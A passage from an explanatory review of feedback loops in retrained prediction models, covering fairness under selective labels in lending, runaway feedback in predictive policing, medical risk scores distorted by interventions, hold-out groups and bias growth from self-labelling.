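Hashimoto and colleagues did not test the all-data rule, but one of their simpler examples is easy to extend to it. Half the users need the answer 1 and half need −1. The model predicts the average of its training data, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the answer they need. The share of users who stay is e^(−loss). A prediction of 0 gives both groups the same loss, but this balance is unstable. Under the latest-batch rule, a small difference in size between the groups grows by about 10% per round, so it becomes ten times as large in about 23 rounds.

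Under the all-data rule, the records of users who have left keep the prediction close to 0. By the same calculation, the difference grows only in proportion to about t^0.16, where t is the number of rounds, so each doubling takes almost 70 times as many rounds as have already passed. The balance is still unstable, but pooling gives the company far more time to notice the problem.

The remedy Hashimoto and colleagues propose is distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that doesn't require the company to know who belongs to which group. It minimises the worst average loss over all populations that differ from the current one by up to a set amount. In practice, it ignores examples with a small loss and gives extra weight to those with a large one. Members of a group that is doing badly have large losses, so they count for more. In the main simulation, the method kept accuracy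 for the smaller group at about 80%.

The researchers also tested the method with 1,000 participants, who typed tweets with the help of an autocomplete system. Half received tweets in African-American English and half in standard American English. The researchers asked whether the participants would keep using the system and simulated later rounds from the answers. For the African-American English tweets, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. These figures are based on what participants said about a short task in which they copied other people's tweets.

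Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with large losses may not belong to the groups that society has reason to protect. Selective labels would be another obstacle in lending, because the method could not give extra weight to refused applicants, whose losses are not measured.

People may also leave for reasons other than errors. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves that a similar loop can arise when people react to how a model treats qualified and unqualified members of their group. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates loan applicants who can opt out, and recommends judging fairness rules together with their effect on participation. Otherwise, a gap between groups may appear to close only because the people who fared worst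 have stopped applying.

### Fairness measured with missing outcomes

To track a group over time, a lender has to measure how it is treating that group now. Valdrighi and colleagues proved in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equality of opportunity always appears perfect among accepted people. The lender can instead predict the missing outcomes of rejected people and calculate fairness for everyone, but prediction errors distort the result.

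They work out the distortion exactly. For each group, let r be the share of people the lender refuses and ε the average prediction error among them, meaning predicted repayment minus true repayment. If the lender wants to know whether two groups are equally creditworthy, then

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

A small prediction error in a group where the lender refuses almost everyone can do more damage than a large error in a group where it refuses few people. The errors cancel if rε is the same in both groups.

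For equality of opportunity, the error multiplies each group's acceptance rate among creditworthy people by

1 − rε/q

where q is the share of the group that appears creditworthy after the lender fills in the missing outcomes. In the invented example below, each group has 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and would repay | 40 of 50 | 72 of 80 |
| Refused, but would repay | 20 of 50 | 9 of 20 |
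| Predicted to repay among the refused | 5 of 50 | 9 of 20 |
| True acceptance rate of creditworthy people | 40/60 = 67% | 72/81 = 89% |
| Measured acceptance rate | 40/45 = 89% | 72/81 = 89% |

The lender appears perfectly fair because it is too pessimistic about the people it refuses in group A. A lender is likely to make this error after refusing a group for a long time, and the error hides the resulting harm.

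Valdrighi and colleagues give conditions that keep the true gap within a chosen tolerance. For two of their three fairness measures, the measured gap and the distortion must each be at most half the tolerance, or 2.5 percentage points if the tolerance is 5. The third measure, equality of opportunity, has a stricter condition. The lender can reduce the distortion by improving its predictions or by refusing fewer people from the group it knows least about.

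It can't observe its errors on refused applicants, so it estimates them from everyone accepted under any past policy. It weights each accepted person by how common such people are among those it refuses now. The weight divides by the chance that at least one past policy would have accepted the person:

1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π_K)

With propensities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, this chance is 0.316, compared with 0.05 under the latest policy alone, so pooling makes the weights much smaller.

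The formula is exact if all the policies decide on the same people. If each batch contains new applicants, the average propensity described earlier gives the right weights. The two methods nearly agree when every propensity is small but differ for people whom many policies would have accepted. The formula also does not account for changes in the mix of applicants between batches, which occur in the simulations because decisions change people's features.

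The learning method trains the policy on data gathered by its most recent version, and trains the model that predicts missing outcomes on all accumulated data. It also penalises policies that would need very large weights, which makes the learned policy more likely to keep accepting some people of every kind.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested it in three simulations based on real data. In the lending simulation, scores run from 1 to 10 and move by one point after each repayment or default. The table compares four methods, including an agent that sees every outcome. The gaps are in percentage points, and each simulation uses a different measure of fairness.

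| Method | Lending gap | Lender's funds, from 1,000 | Bail gap | School admission gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 38 | 1,625 | 9 | 15 |
| Fairness penalty on accepted people | 37 | 1,627 | 6 | 14 |
| Same penalty, seeing every outcome | 5 | 1,157 | 8 | 12 |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | 3 | 1,246 | 5 | 12 |

In lending, the penalty measured on accepted people had almost no effect, because it is always zero for equality of opportunity. The new method matched the agent with full information and made more profit. The two agents also learn in different ways, so full information is not an upper limit on performance here. Enforcing fairness still cut the lender's profit by about 60%, from 625 to 246.

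The evidence is weaker in the other simulations. No method brought the school admission gap below the 5-point target, and the gap differs by only a few points between methods. Valdrighi and colleagues attribute this to the students' starting positions, which the school's decisions can do little to change.

The method's guarantee holds only if every kind of refused applicant had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. In a version that always refused people with a propensity below 25%, the lending gap was 5 points, so the method can still work when this condition is violated to some extent. It is unlikely to work with a strict cut-off that has never moved.

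### Equal decisions and unequal wealth

Even an accurate measure of equal treatment can miss a growing gap in living standards. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a lending simulator that tracks both. It draws its applicants from census data and repeats three stages:

1. The lender sees the applicants and decides whom to accept.
2. Accepted applicants repay or default. Repayment earns the lender interest and increases the borrower's wealth, while a default costs the lender the whole loan.
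3. Borrowers' wealth and past decisions determine who applies next. People in a group that the lender keeps refusing gradually stop applying.

Wealth and application histories carry over from step to step, and the lender updates its policy after a fixed number of steps. The simulator combines selective labels with a population that responds to the lender's decisions.

Palit and colleagues compare equality of opportunity with equality of outcome, which they define as equal average wealth. The two can conflict when one group has a larger share of creditworthy people. In another invented example, 75 out of 100 people in one group are creditworthy and 50 out of 100 in another. The lender accepts 80% of creditworthy people in each group, and every repaid loan adds 1,000 to the borrower's wealth. Average wealth then rises by 600 in the first group and 400 in the second, so the wealth gap grows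 by 200 each round even though the lender satisfies equality of opportunity.

In the simulations, lenders trained for equality of opportunity met their target early, after which the rule no longer constrained them and they behaved much like lenders trained only for profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the researchers instead penalised differences in average wealth, the wealth gap closed, nearly everyone received a loan at some point, and the lender kept about two thirds of the maximum profit.

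These results depended on the learning method as well as the target. A method designed for populations that respond to the policy did better than standard reinforcement learning, which ended up accepting almost everyone.

In the simulator, a borrower who defaults loses nothing, which makes generous lending look safer than it is. A loan can raise a group's average wealth but never lower it, so the active harm in Liu and colleagues' model can't occur. The main loss from lending too much falls on the lender. If a default reduced wealth, some people who never received a loan might be better off without one, and equality of outcome might require a different policy.

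### Which studies learn from data

The choice between training on the latest batch and on all accumulated data matters only if the lender has something to learn. Much of the theory on delayed impact assumes that the lender already knows how scores relate to repayment, so the choice doesn't matter there.

| Study | Retraining | Knowledge of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None, one round only | Lender knows the repayment curve |
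| *Fairness is not Static* | Demonstration lender fits cut-offs after accepting everyone for 200 steps | Lender starts with outcomes for everyone |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Every round, on current users only | Model learns from all current users |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Repeated, with pooled data for the prediction model | Lender sees outcomes for accepted people only |
| Palit and colleagues | After each fixed run of steps | Lender sees outcomes for accepted people only |

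*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) also studies repeated decisions and warns that fairness rules applied at each step may not produce equality in the long run. But according to Valdrighi and colleagues, it doesn't consider how the decision-maker learns from incomplete data. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) comes closer, because its model of lending over many steps includes the lender's estimates of repayment.

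None of the five studies in the table compares both data rules on the same population. But their models differ in their assumptions about what a decision changes, and these differences suggest when each rule would work.

### When old outcomes stay valid

In Liu and colleagues' model, loans change people's scores, but the repayment rate at each score stays the same. *Fairness is not Static* and Valdrighi and colleagues make the same assumption in their lending simulations. The result is covariate shift, so old loans remain good evidence once the lender reweights them to match its current applicants.

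Suppose that in the three-band example, group A's high band has shrunk from 20% to 10% of the group and its low band has grown from 60% to 70%. If everyone in the group received a loan, 52% would now repay, down from 57%. A lender that gave equal weight to the old and new applications would estimate 54.5%, even if it knew each band's repayment rate exactly.

A default may break the assumption that a score band's repayment rate stays constant. For example, a band of 100 people who repay 50% of the time might be joined by 50 others whose scores fell after a default. If the newcomers lost their jobs for good, they may also repay 50% of the time, and the old records remain accurate. But if they had one unlucky month and still repay 75% of the time, the band's true rate rises to 58%. Averaging four old batches with one new batch of equal size would give about 52%. The latest batch alone would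 give the right rate on average, provided the lender still lends to the band.

The relationship can also change because people decide whether to become qualified. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft Research, a university admits students by test score and updates its cut-off each year. In one group, qualified students score above 1200, and in another they score above 1500. A cut-off of 1400 gives the first group less reason to invest in their education, since many would miss it even if they became qualified. The next year, fewer people with scores between 1200 and 1500 are qualified, and the university raises its cut-off to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

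The old records now overstate how many people in that range are qualified, so a university that pooled them with newer ones would predict less accurately. It would also raise its cut-off more slowly, which would preserve the first group's incentive for longer but would not remove the cause of the decline. In the research behind the example, subsidising the cost of becoming qualified, such as school fees, raised the disadvantaged group's qualification rate in the long run.

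## When decisions alter the record: policing and medicine

In policing and medicine, a decision can make the record misleading. Officers log more crime where they patrol more, even if crime is equally common everywhere. When a hospital treats a patient in time, it records a good outcome, which doesn't show that the patient was in danger. By contrast, a university that raises its cut-off may discourage some students, but its records still show correctly who is qualified.

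The patrol loop is self-fulfilling, while the hospital loop is self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls the latter kind "self-negating". In both kinds of loop, the value of old data depends on how good the records were before anyone used the model.

### Patrols that follow the record

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a police force with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. They distinguish discovered incidents, which the officer sees on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents phone in. With discovered incidents only, the model works like an urn of coloured balls:

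1. The urn starts with one red ball for each recorded incident in A and one black ball for each in B.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

No ball leaves the urn, so this model represents training on all accumulated data. The police force wants each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

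If the two crime rates are equal, each neighbourhood should get half the patrols. In the model, A's share instead settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 6 red and 4 black balls, the final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 60 and 40, the average is still 60%, but the standard deviation is only 5 points, so patrols are less likely to end up near an equal split when the biased record is longer.

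If the crime rates differ at all, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where the correct split of patrols is about 48% to 52%.

### How much keeping old records helps

"Eventually" can mean a very long time, and how long depends heavily on which data the force uses. Suppose A's crime rate is 11% and B's is 10%, the force makes 1,000 patrols per batch, and the record starts with 50 incidents in each neighbourhood. The table shows A's share of patrols, ignoring random variation.

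| Batches so far | Latest batch | All data | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| 10 | 72% | 55% | 52% |
| 50 | 99% | 58% | 52% |

The number of incidents the officer finds in a neighbourhood is the number of patrols there times its crime rate. Under the latest-batch rule, the odds of patrolling A rather than B therefore grow by a factor of 1.1 after each batch, reaching ten to one after 25 batches. Under the all-data rule, A's count grows roughly as B's count to the power of 1.1, so the odds grow only as B's count to the power of 0.1. B's record would have to become about ten billion times as long for the odds to reach ten to one.

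The latest-batch rule also has the worse outcome when the crime rates are equal. A's share drifts at random until a batch contains no incidents from one of the neighbourhoods, after which the officer never goes there again. With about 100 incidents per batch and a starting share of 60%, this takes roughly 135 batches on average. Under the all-data rule, both neighbourhoods keep some patrols.

Keeping old records in the training data slows the runaway feedback but doesn't remove the bias. Pooling batches averages out random errors, but every batch overstates crime in the neighbourhood with more patrols.

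### Correcting the count

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. If A gets 90% of patrols, the force discards 90% of the incidents it discovers in A and 10% of those it discovers in B.

If s is A's share of the balls, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is s · λ_A · (1 − s), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − s) · λ_B · s. Both contain the factor s(1 − s), so new balls enter in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the patrol pattern. Weighting each incident by the inverse of its neighbourhood's share of patrols would have the same effect, and a lender does this when it divides by the propensity.

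In the following invented run, both neighbourhoods have a crime rate of 10%, the force makes 1,000 patrols per batch, and the record starts at 60 to 40.

| Batches so far | Uncorrected record (A, B) | A's share | Corrected record (A, B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 40 | 60% | 60, 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 120, 80 | 60% | 84, 64 | 57% |
| 2 | 180, 120 | 60% | 109, 89 | 55% |
| 10 | 660, 440 | 60% | 308, 288 | 52% |

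The correction applies only to new incidents, so the original bias fades as these accumulate. If the force used only the latest corrected batch, A's share would average 50% straight away, but each batch would contain only about 48 incidents, so the share would typically be off by 7 points.

The correction assumes that an officer who visits a neighbourhood discovers crime at its true rate. If officers searched more people in A than in B, the corrected record would still overstate crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may not work when discovered or reported incidents don't track true crime rates.

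### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already shown a runaway loop in 2016 with data from Oakland, California. According to Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac used police records of drug crime and estimated where drug users lived from public health surveys. They then simulated patrols with PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime, like an earthquake, temporarily raises the risk of others nearby. Its predictions differed substantially from the estimated pattern of drug use and repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods.

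The starting record was very uneven. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), Lum and Isaac found about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but notes that the study didn't examine any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol says its software uses no data on race, but this doesn't address bias in the crime records.

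The estimates of drug use may also be inaccurate because they rely on home addresses, and people may buy or use drugs far from home. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, argues that home addresses are a reasonable guide because about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on these estimates. If police find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them, the data become unrepresentative even if they were representative at first.

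Ensign and colleagues used the same data to set up their urn. The two areas with the longest records had 609 and 379 past incidents, and estimated drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents per day. The busier area should therefore get 56.7% of patrols, but it had 62% of the starting record. In the simulation, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Over 1,000 days, patrols converged on the busier area alone.

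They report similar results without this forgetting. The direction should be the same, but the pace much slower. With these counts and rates, a calculation that ignores chance gives the busier area a share of about 94% after 1,000 days with forgetting and about 70% without it.

Reported incidents reduce the error because residents can report crime even when no officer is present. If discovered and reported incidents have equal weight and both follow the true rates, the model's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols in the long run. Real reports may also be biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others in which districts where victims reported less crime received fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

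Ensign and colleagues also tested their correction on PredPol, which they retrained every day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right level. When they filtered the incidents before each retraining, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around that level. A police force could apply this filter without access to the software's code.

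### Short and long histories in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of data rules in policing. They used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in the city from 1 January 2019, and compared PredPol with kernel density estimation (KDE), a simpler method that police use to find hot spots. KDE places a smooth bump on the map at each past crime and adds up the bumps.

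Semsar and colleagues ran KDE with two lengths of history. The short version used the last month of records. They define the long version as using one year, but their method gave it all the detected and reported crimes available. The data began in January 2018, so the long history covered one year at the start and almost 22 months by the end. The long version therefore follows the all-data rule, while the short version uses a sliding window. Since the patrols changed every day, even one month of data came from about 30 different patrol plans.

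Each day, the simulation assigned officers to neighbourhoods and decided at random which of that day's crimes they detected. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and two had a 75% chance between them. The researchers ran eight scenarios 20 times each. The scenarios used 40 or 400 officers, included or excluded crimes reported by residents, and covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

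The long-history KDE changed most slowly in many scenarios, but the number depends on the measure of fairness.

| Fairness measure | Scenarios in which long-history KDE changed slowest |
|---|---|
| Gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods | 50% |
| Gap in police relative to crime between Black and White neighbourhoods | 37.5% |
| Inequality of police numbers across all neighbourhoods | 75% |
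| Inequality of police relative to crime across all neighbourhoods | 75% |

With three methods, each would be slowest in about a third of scenarios by chance. The 37.5% result (three of eight scenarios) is therefore no evidence that a long history slows that kind of bias. The two 75% results are stronger evidence and fit the urn model, in which a large stock of old incidents limits the effect of new ones.

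The long-history method changed slowly, but averaged over the 300 days, it had the largest racial gap in police share in 75% of scenarios and the largest racial gap in police relative to crime in 87.5%. It was more accurate than the short-history method and spread officers more evenly across neighbourhoods, but it treated Black and White neighbourhoods less equally. If a method starts with a large gap, keeping all the data can preserve it.

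PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight scenarios and usually had the smallest racial gaps. But its distribution of police across neighbourhoods became less equal over time in all eight scenarios, while the long-history KDE's did so in three. By the last day, the long-history KDE was the most accurate method in six scenarios, so the ranking might change in a longer simulation.

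When PredPol used all crime records, its patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and those it most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. A feedback loop amplifies whatever pattern is in the data, and that pattern can differ between cities and types of crime.

However, Semsar and colleagues measure over-policing against the city's crime database, which they treat as a complete list of crimes. If past policing inflated the records for Black neighbourhoods, the simulation would understate over-policing there. The researchers also assume that residents report crime equally often everywhere and that patrols don't deter crime.

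Field evidence on long-term feedback is scarce. Semsar and colleagues mention a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. But the trial didn't test what happens when police use an algorithm for a long time and retrain it on the results.

### When treatment hides the risk

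In medicine, a correct prediction can lead to data that make it look wrong. Suppose a model flags a patient as high-risk, doctors intervene, and the patient recovers. If the hospital retrains the model on this outcome without accounting for the intervention, the new model learns to rate similar patients as low-risk.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that increases the risk of emergency admission. A risk score identifies the danger, so doctors take patients off the drug and fewer of them need emergency care. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes underestimates the drug's danger.

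They call this "naive updating" and analyse it under the latest-batch rule. If ρₜ is the risk score after t updates for a given kind of patient, then

ρₜ₊₁ = h(ρₜ)

where h gives the patient's actual risk after doctors have responded to the old score. A higher score prompts more intervention, which lowers the actual risk, so successive scores alternate around a single balance point, like the self-defeating predictions in the one-number example. They may settle there, but if the response is strong enough, they end up switching between two values forever.

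A hypothetical hospital illustrates both data rules. One group of patients has a 40% risk without extra care and a 10% risk with it. Doctors give the extra care if the risk score is at least 20%. In year 0 there is no score and nobody gets the care. The number of patients is the same each year.

| Year | Score, latest batch | Actual risk | Score, all data | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
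| 2 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 17.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| 6 | 10% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 40% | 10% | 18.6% | 40% |

Under the latest-batch rule, the hospital withdraws the extra care every second year. Under the all-data rule, it does so every third year from year 4. Pooling helps here, but the pooled score stays near 20%, which matches neither the risk with care nor the risk without it.

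Even a score that settles down can mislead. Suppose another group's risk is 50% without extra care, and each 10 points of predicted risk prompts enough care to lower the actual risk by 6 points. The score can settle at about 31%, because 50 − 0.6 × 31 is about 31. This accurately predicts the patients' risk when doctors use the score, but their risk without extra care is still 50%. A patient with an untreatable condition and a 35% risk would rank above them, although extra care wouldn't help that patient. Liley and colleagues show that settled scores don't generally minimise bad outcomes for a given amount of care.

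They also prove that a better-fitting method can appear to perform worse after deployment, because doctors' responses to the previous score have changed the outcomes. A hospital might then reject an improvement.

Old data could help a hospital estimate how its interventions work and detect scores that switch back and forth. But an old model may be wrong about new patients for two reasons, and outcomes alone don't distinguish between them. The disease or the population may have changed, in which case the hospital should discard old records. Or doctors may have acted on the model, in which case the oldest records may be the only ones that show the untreated risk. In the first hypothetical hospital, recording who received the extra care would be enough to recover both the 40% and the 10%, provided the treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike.

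Another remedy is to keep using the old scores alongside each new one. Doctors would first act on the original score of 40%, then use the new score of 10% as an estimate of the remaining risk. The original care would continue, but successive scores could prompt more and more interventions. Liley and colleagues find that this method can bring everyone to a similar level of risk in some simple settings but can behave chaotically in others.

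### How much retraining harms hospital models

HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports a simulation in which a model for predicting deaths lost 9 to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly doesn't flag, after one retraining. The researchers kept the share of deaths it caught at 90%. The model also lost 8 to 15% of its specificity when they built it after doctors had started using another model for kidney injury. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that preventing one condition, such as sepsis, can also prevent a death that would have followed, which changes the data for a model that predicts death.

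The effect may be much smaller in practice. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They used surveys and chart reviews of 100 consecutive alerts to choose realistic values for a retraining simulation. The area under the ROC curve changed by less than 2% at any one retraining, although the changes added up over time.

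In the simulation setting closest to the hospital's experience, the model flags 70% of patients who would deteriorate, and alerts save 10% of those flagged. Of 1,000 patients who would deteriorate, the hospital would then record 70 as safe because of the alerts. If alerts saved half of the flagged patients, it would record 350 as safe and retraining would do far more damage, so a more effective warning system is harder to retrain.

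Colacci and colleagues suggest removing patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate before each retraining. This removes the patients whom the alert saved, but also those who were never going to deteriorate. Suppose that among 100 patients with alerts, 30 deteriorate anyway, 3 are saved and 67 were never in danger. The hospital would discard 67 correct records to remove 3 misleading ones, and every remaining patient with an alert would be one who deteriorated. The method may help overall, but it could make the next model overestimate the risk for such patients.

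### False alarms that come true

Medical predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die, doctors may switch to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The hospital's data then appear to confirm the prediction.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, they changed that patient's recorded outcome to death before the next update. They then measured the false positive rate, the share of survivors predicted to die, on unaltered records.

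In a direct comparison of several rules for choosing training data, the false positive rate rose most when the model took one training step on the latest batch alone. Fully retraining on the past year's data was also among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a change in the hospital's record system. Methods that kept the original training data and all later data had the smallest increase.

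Old records help here because the simulated hospital collected them before the model had influenced anyone's care. In Oakland, by contrast, the oldest records already reflected uneven policing. Keeping all the data ties a model to its earliest records, which helps only if those records are better than later ones.

Retraining on all the data still didn't solve the problem. In another test, a model the researchers never updated outperformed one they updated each year on all the data, though the updated model was much better without the feedback loop. A common measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, could also fail to reveal the damage. For one type of model, it stayed stable while the false positive rate climbed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order.

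These results mostly describe a worst case in which doctors follow every prediction and every false alarm leads to a death. When the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement, the false positive rate usually rose more slowly. The most effective remedy tested was removing every patient flagged by the model from the data before retraining, which worked nearly as well as removing only the wrongly recorded deaths.

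*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared frequent and infrequent updates on income data with the same kind of false labels. Frequent updates did no more harm than infrequent ones when the model kept all its data. They did more harm when it used a sliding window, especially once the original records had dropped out of the window.

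Keeping the original records dilutes the errors in new ones. Suppose a hospital starts with 10,000 correct records, 90% of patients would survive, and the model wrongly flags 20% of survivors. Then 18% of new records are wrong. After 10,000 new patients, 9% of the accumulated records are wrong, and after 20,000, 12% are. In a window that contains only new patients, 18% are wrong from the start. These figures assume a fixed false positive rate, but retraining on wrong records tends to raise it.

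Adam and colleagues treat prevented outcomes as a different problem that needs different methods. Their results therefore support keeping old data when false alarms cause the errors, but don't show how well this works when successful treatment causes the errors.

### Patients whose care the model does not influence

A hospital can keep some patients in a hold-out group and train the next model on their outcomes. It doesn't calculate risk scores for these patients, so the scores can't affect their care or the resulting data. This is similar to random acceptance in lending and hiring. If the hospital chooses the group at random, it can also compare outcomes with and without the score, as in a clinical trial. Liley and colleagues describe hold-out groups as a straightforward and potentially practical remedy.

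The group must be large enough to give the hospital sufficient data for an accurate model, but a larger group leaves more people without the score's benefits. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a best size exists and methods for estimating it, and demonstrates the methods on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

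In an invented example, a health service has 100,000 patients between updates. A perfect score would prevent 10 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. A model trained on n held-out patients prevents 1/n fewer bad outcomes per patient than a perfect score, so training on 1,000 held-out patients leads to one extra bad outcome per 1,000 patients.

| Hold-out group | Extra bad outcomes in the group | Extra bad outcomes among other patients | Total |
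|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| 3,200 | 32 | 30 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 | 109 |

Under these assumptions, the best size for the hold-out group is √(N/c), where N is the number of patients and c is the benefit a held-out patient loses. This is about 3,160 here, or 3% of patients. With only 1,000 patients, it would be about 316, or almost a third, so a hospital of that size would have good reason to share a hold-out group with other hospitals.

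The hospital would also have good reason to use the all-data rule for held-out patients, even if it discarded everyone else's old records. The model hasn't influenced the held-out patients' care, so their records become misleading only if the disease, the population or ordinary treatment changes. In practice, the model may still have some influence, because doctors who have used a score for years may apply what they learned from it to patients without one.

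Hold-out groups raise an ethical problem because the people in them may come to harm that the score could have prevented. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) assesses these groups against the duties to benefit patients, avoid harming them, respect their choices and treat them fairly. It also discusses informed consent, honesty with patients and clinical equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better.

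Equipoise is easiest to defend when a score is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Once there is good evidence that it helps, keeping a hold-out group means withholding something that works. The argument for continuing is that an outdated or badly retrained model could harm many more patients later, but, as with test loans, the people who bear the risk are mostly not the ones who benefit. A hospital could reduce the conflict by excluding from the group those patients for whom a missed warning would be most dangerous, but it would then have no clean data on the patients who most need an accurate score.

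## When a model supplies its own training labels

A hold-out group or a test loan yields a real outcome, but somebody has to bear the risk. An institution can avoid that risk by letting the current model predict the missing outcomes and training the next model on those predictions as if they were observations. A lender can do this for applicants it refused, and a college for students its staff have no time to assess.

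The result depends on how the organisation turns a prediction into a label. In an invented example, 65 of a lender's first 100 borrowers in a score band repaid. The lender needs a 70% repayment rate to break even, so it refuses the next 100 applicants from the band and fills in their outcomes from the model's predictions.

| How the lender labels the 100 refused applicants | Labelled as repaying | New estimate, latest batch | New estimate, all data |
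|---|---|---|---|
| By its decision (refusal counts as default) | 0 | 0% | 32.5% |
| By the more likely outcome | 100 | 100% | 82.5% |
| By a random draw with a 65% chance of repayment | about 65 | about 65% | about 65% |

Two of the methods drastically change the lender's estimate for the band, in opposite directions, even though the lender has learned nothing new about it. Pooling the batches only slows these changes. If the lender keeps counting refusals as defaults, the pooled estimate falls to 6.5% after nine batches.

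Random draws leave the estimate unchanged on average but make it look too certain. After nine batches, the lender has 1,000 records for the band, which give an apparent standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Only 100 of those records are real, and the standard error calculated from them alone is 4.8 points.

### How far a bias can grow

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied self-labelling under the all-data rule. Their introductory example is a set of photographs of female health workers, two thirds nurses and one third doctors, who look the same in the pictures. A model that always gives the more likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse". If the new photographs double the size of the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%.

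They also prove a limit on the bias. In each round, the pool gains m examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model. Suppose each model exaggerates the bias in its own training data by at most δ, and let b be the final bias relative to the human labels. In the long run, model labels make up a share k/(m + k) of the pool, so the pool has a bias of b · k/(m + k). The next model adds δ to this:

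b = b · k/(m + k) + δ

which gives

b = δ · (m + k)/m

The bias therefore stays below 2δ if half of the new labels come from the model, and below 5δ if 80% do. These bounds hold if δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows and the inputs always come from the same population.

In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs and δ was small. With 80% model labels, the share of images that the model classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds of retraining, a slight increase in bias. Accuracy improved as the dataset grew.

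In a second experiment, which used photographs of activities such as cooking, the limit was too high to rule out any outcome. For activities with a female majority, 70% of the people in the data were female, but the first model predicted "female" for 90%, so δ was 20 points. With 80% of the labels coming from the model, the limit was 100 points. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time for these activities. Predictions for activities with a male majority became more male.

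An organisation can estimate δ before it starts self-labelling by comparing the first model's predictions with its training data. If the first model already exaggerates a difference between groups, self-labelling is likely to exaggerate it further.

### When applicants adapt to the labels

Taori and Hashimoto assume that nobody reacts to the model. Xie and Zhang (2024) study what happens when people do react, in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*. In their main example, a college retrains an admissions classifier every year. Applicants know last year's rule, and those near the cut-off improve just enough to reach it. The improvement is genuine, so an applicant with better features is more likely to be qualified.

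Each year, the college adds N applicants labeled by its latest classifier and K people labeled by human experts to its training data. N is much larger than K, and the college never discards old data.

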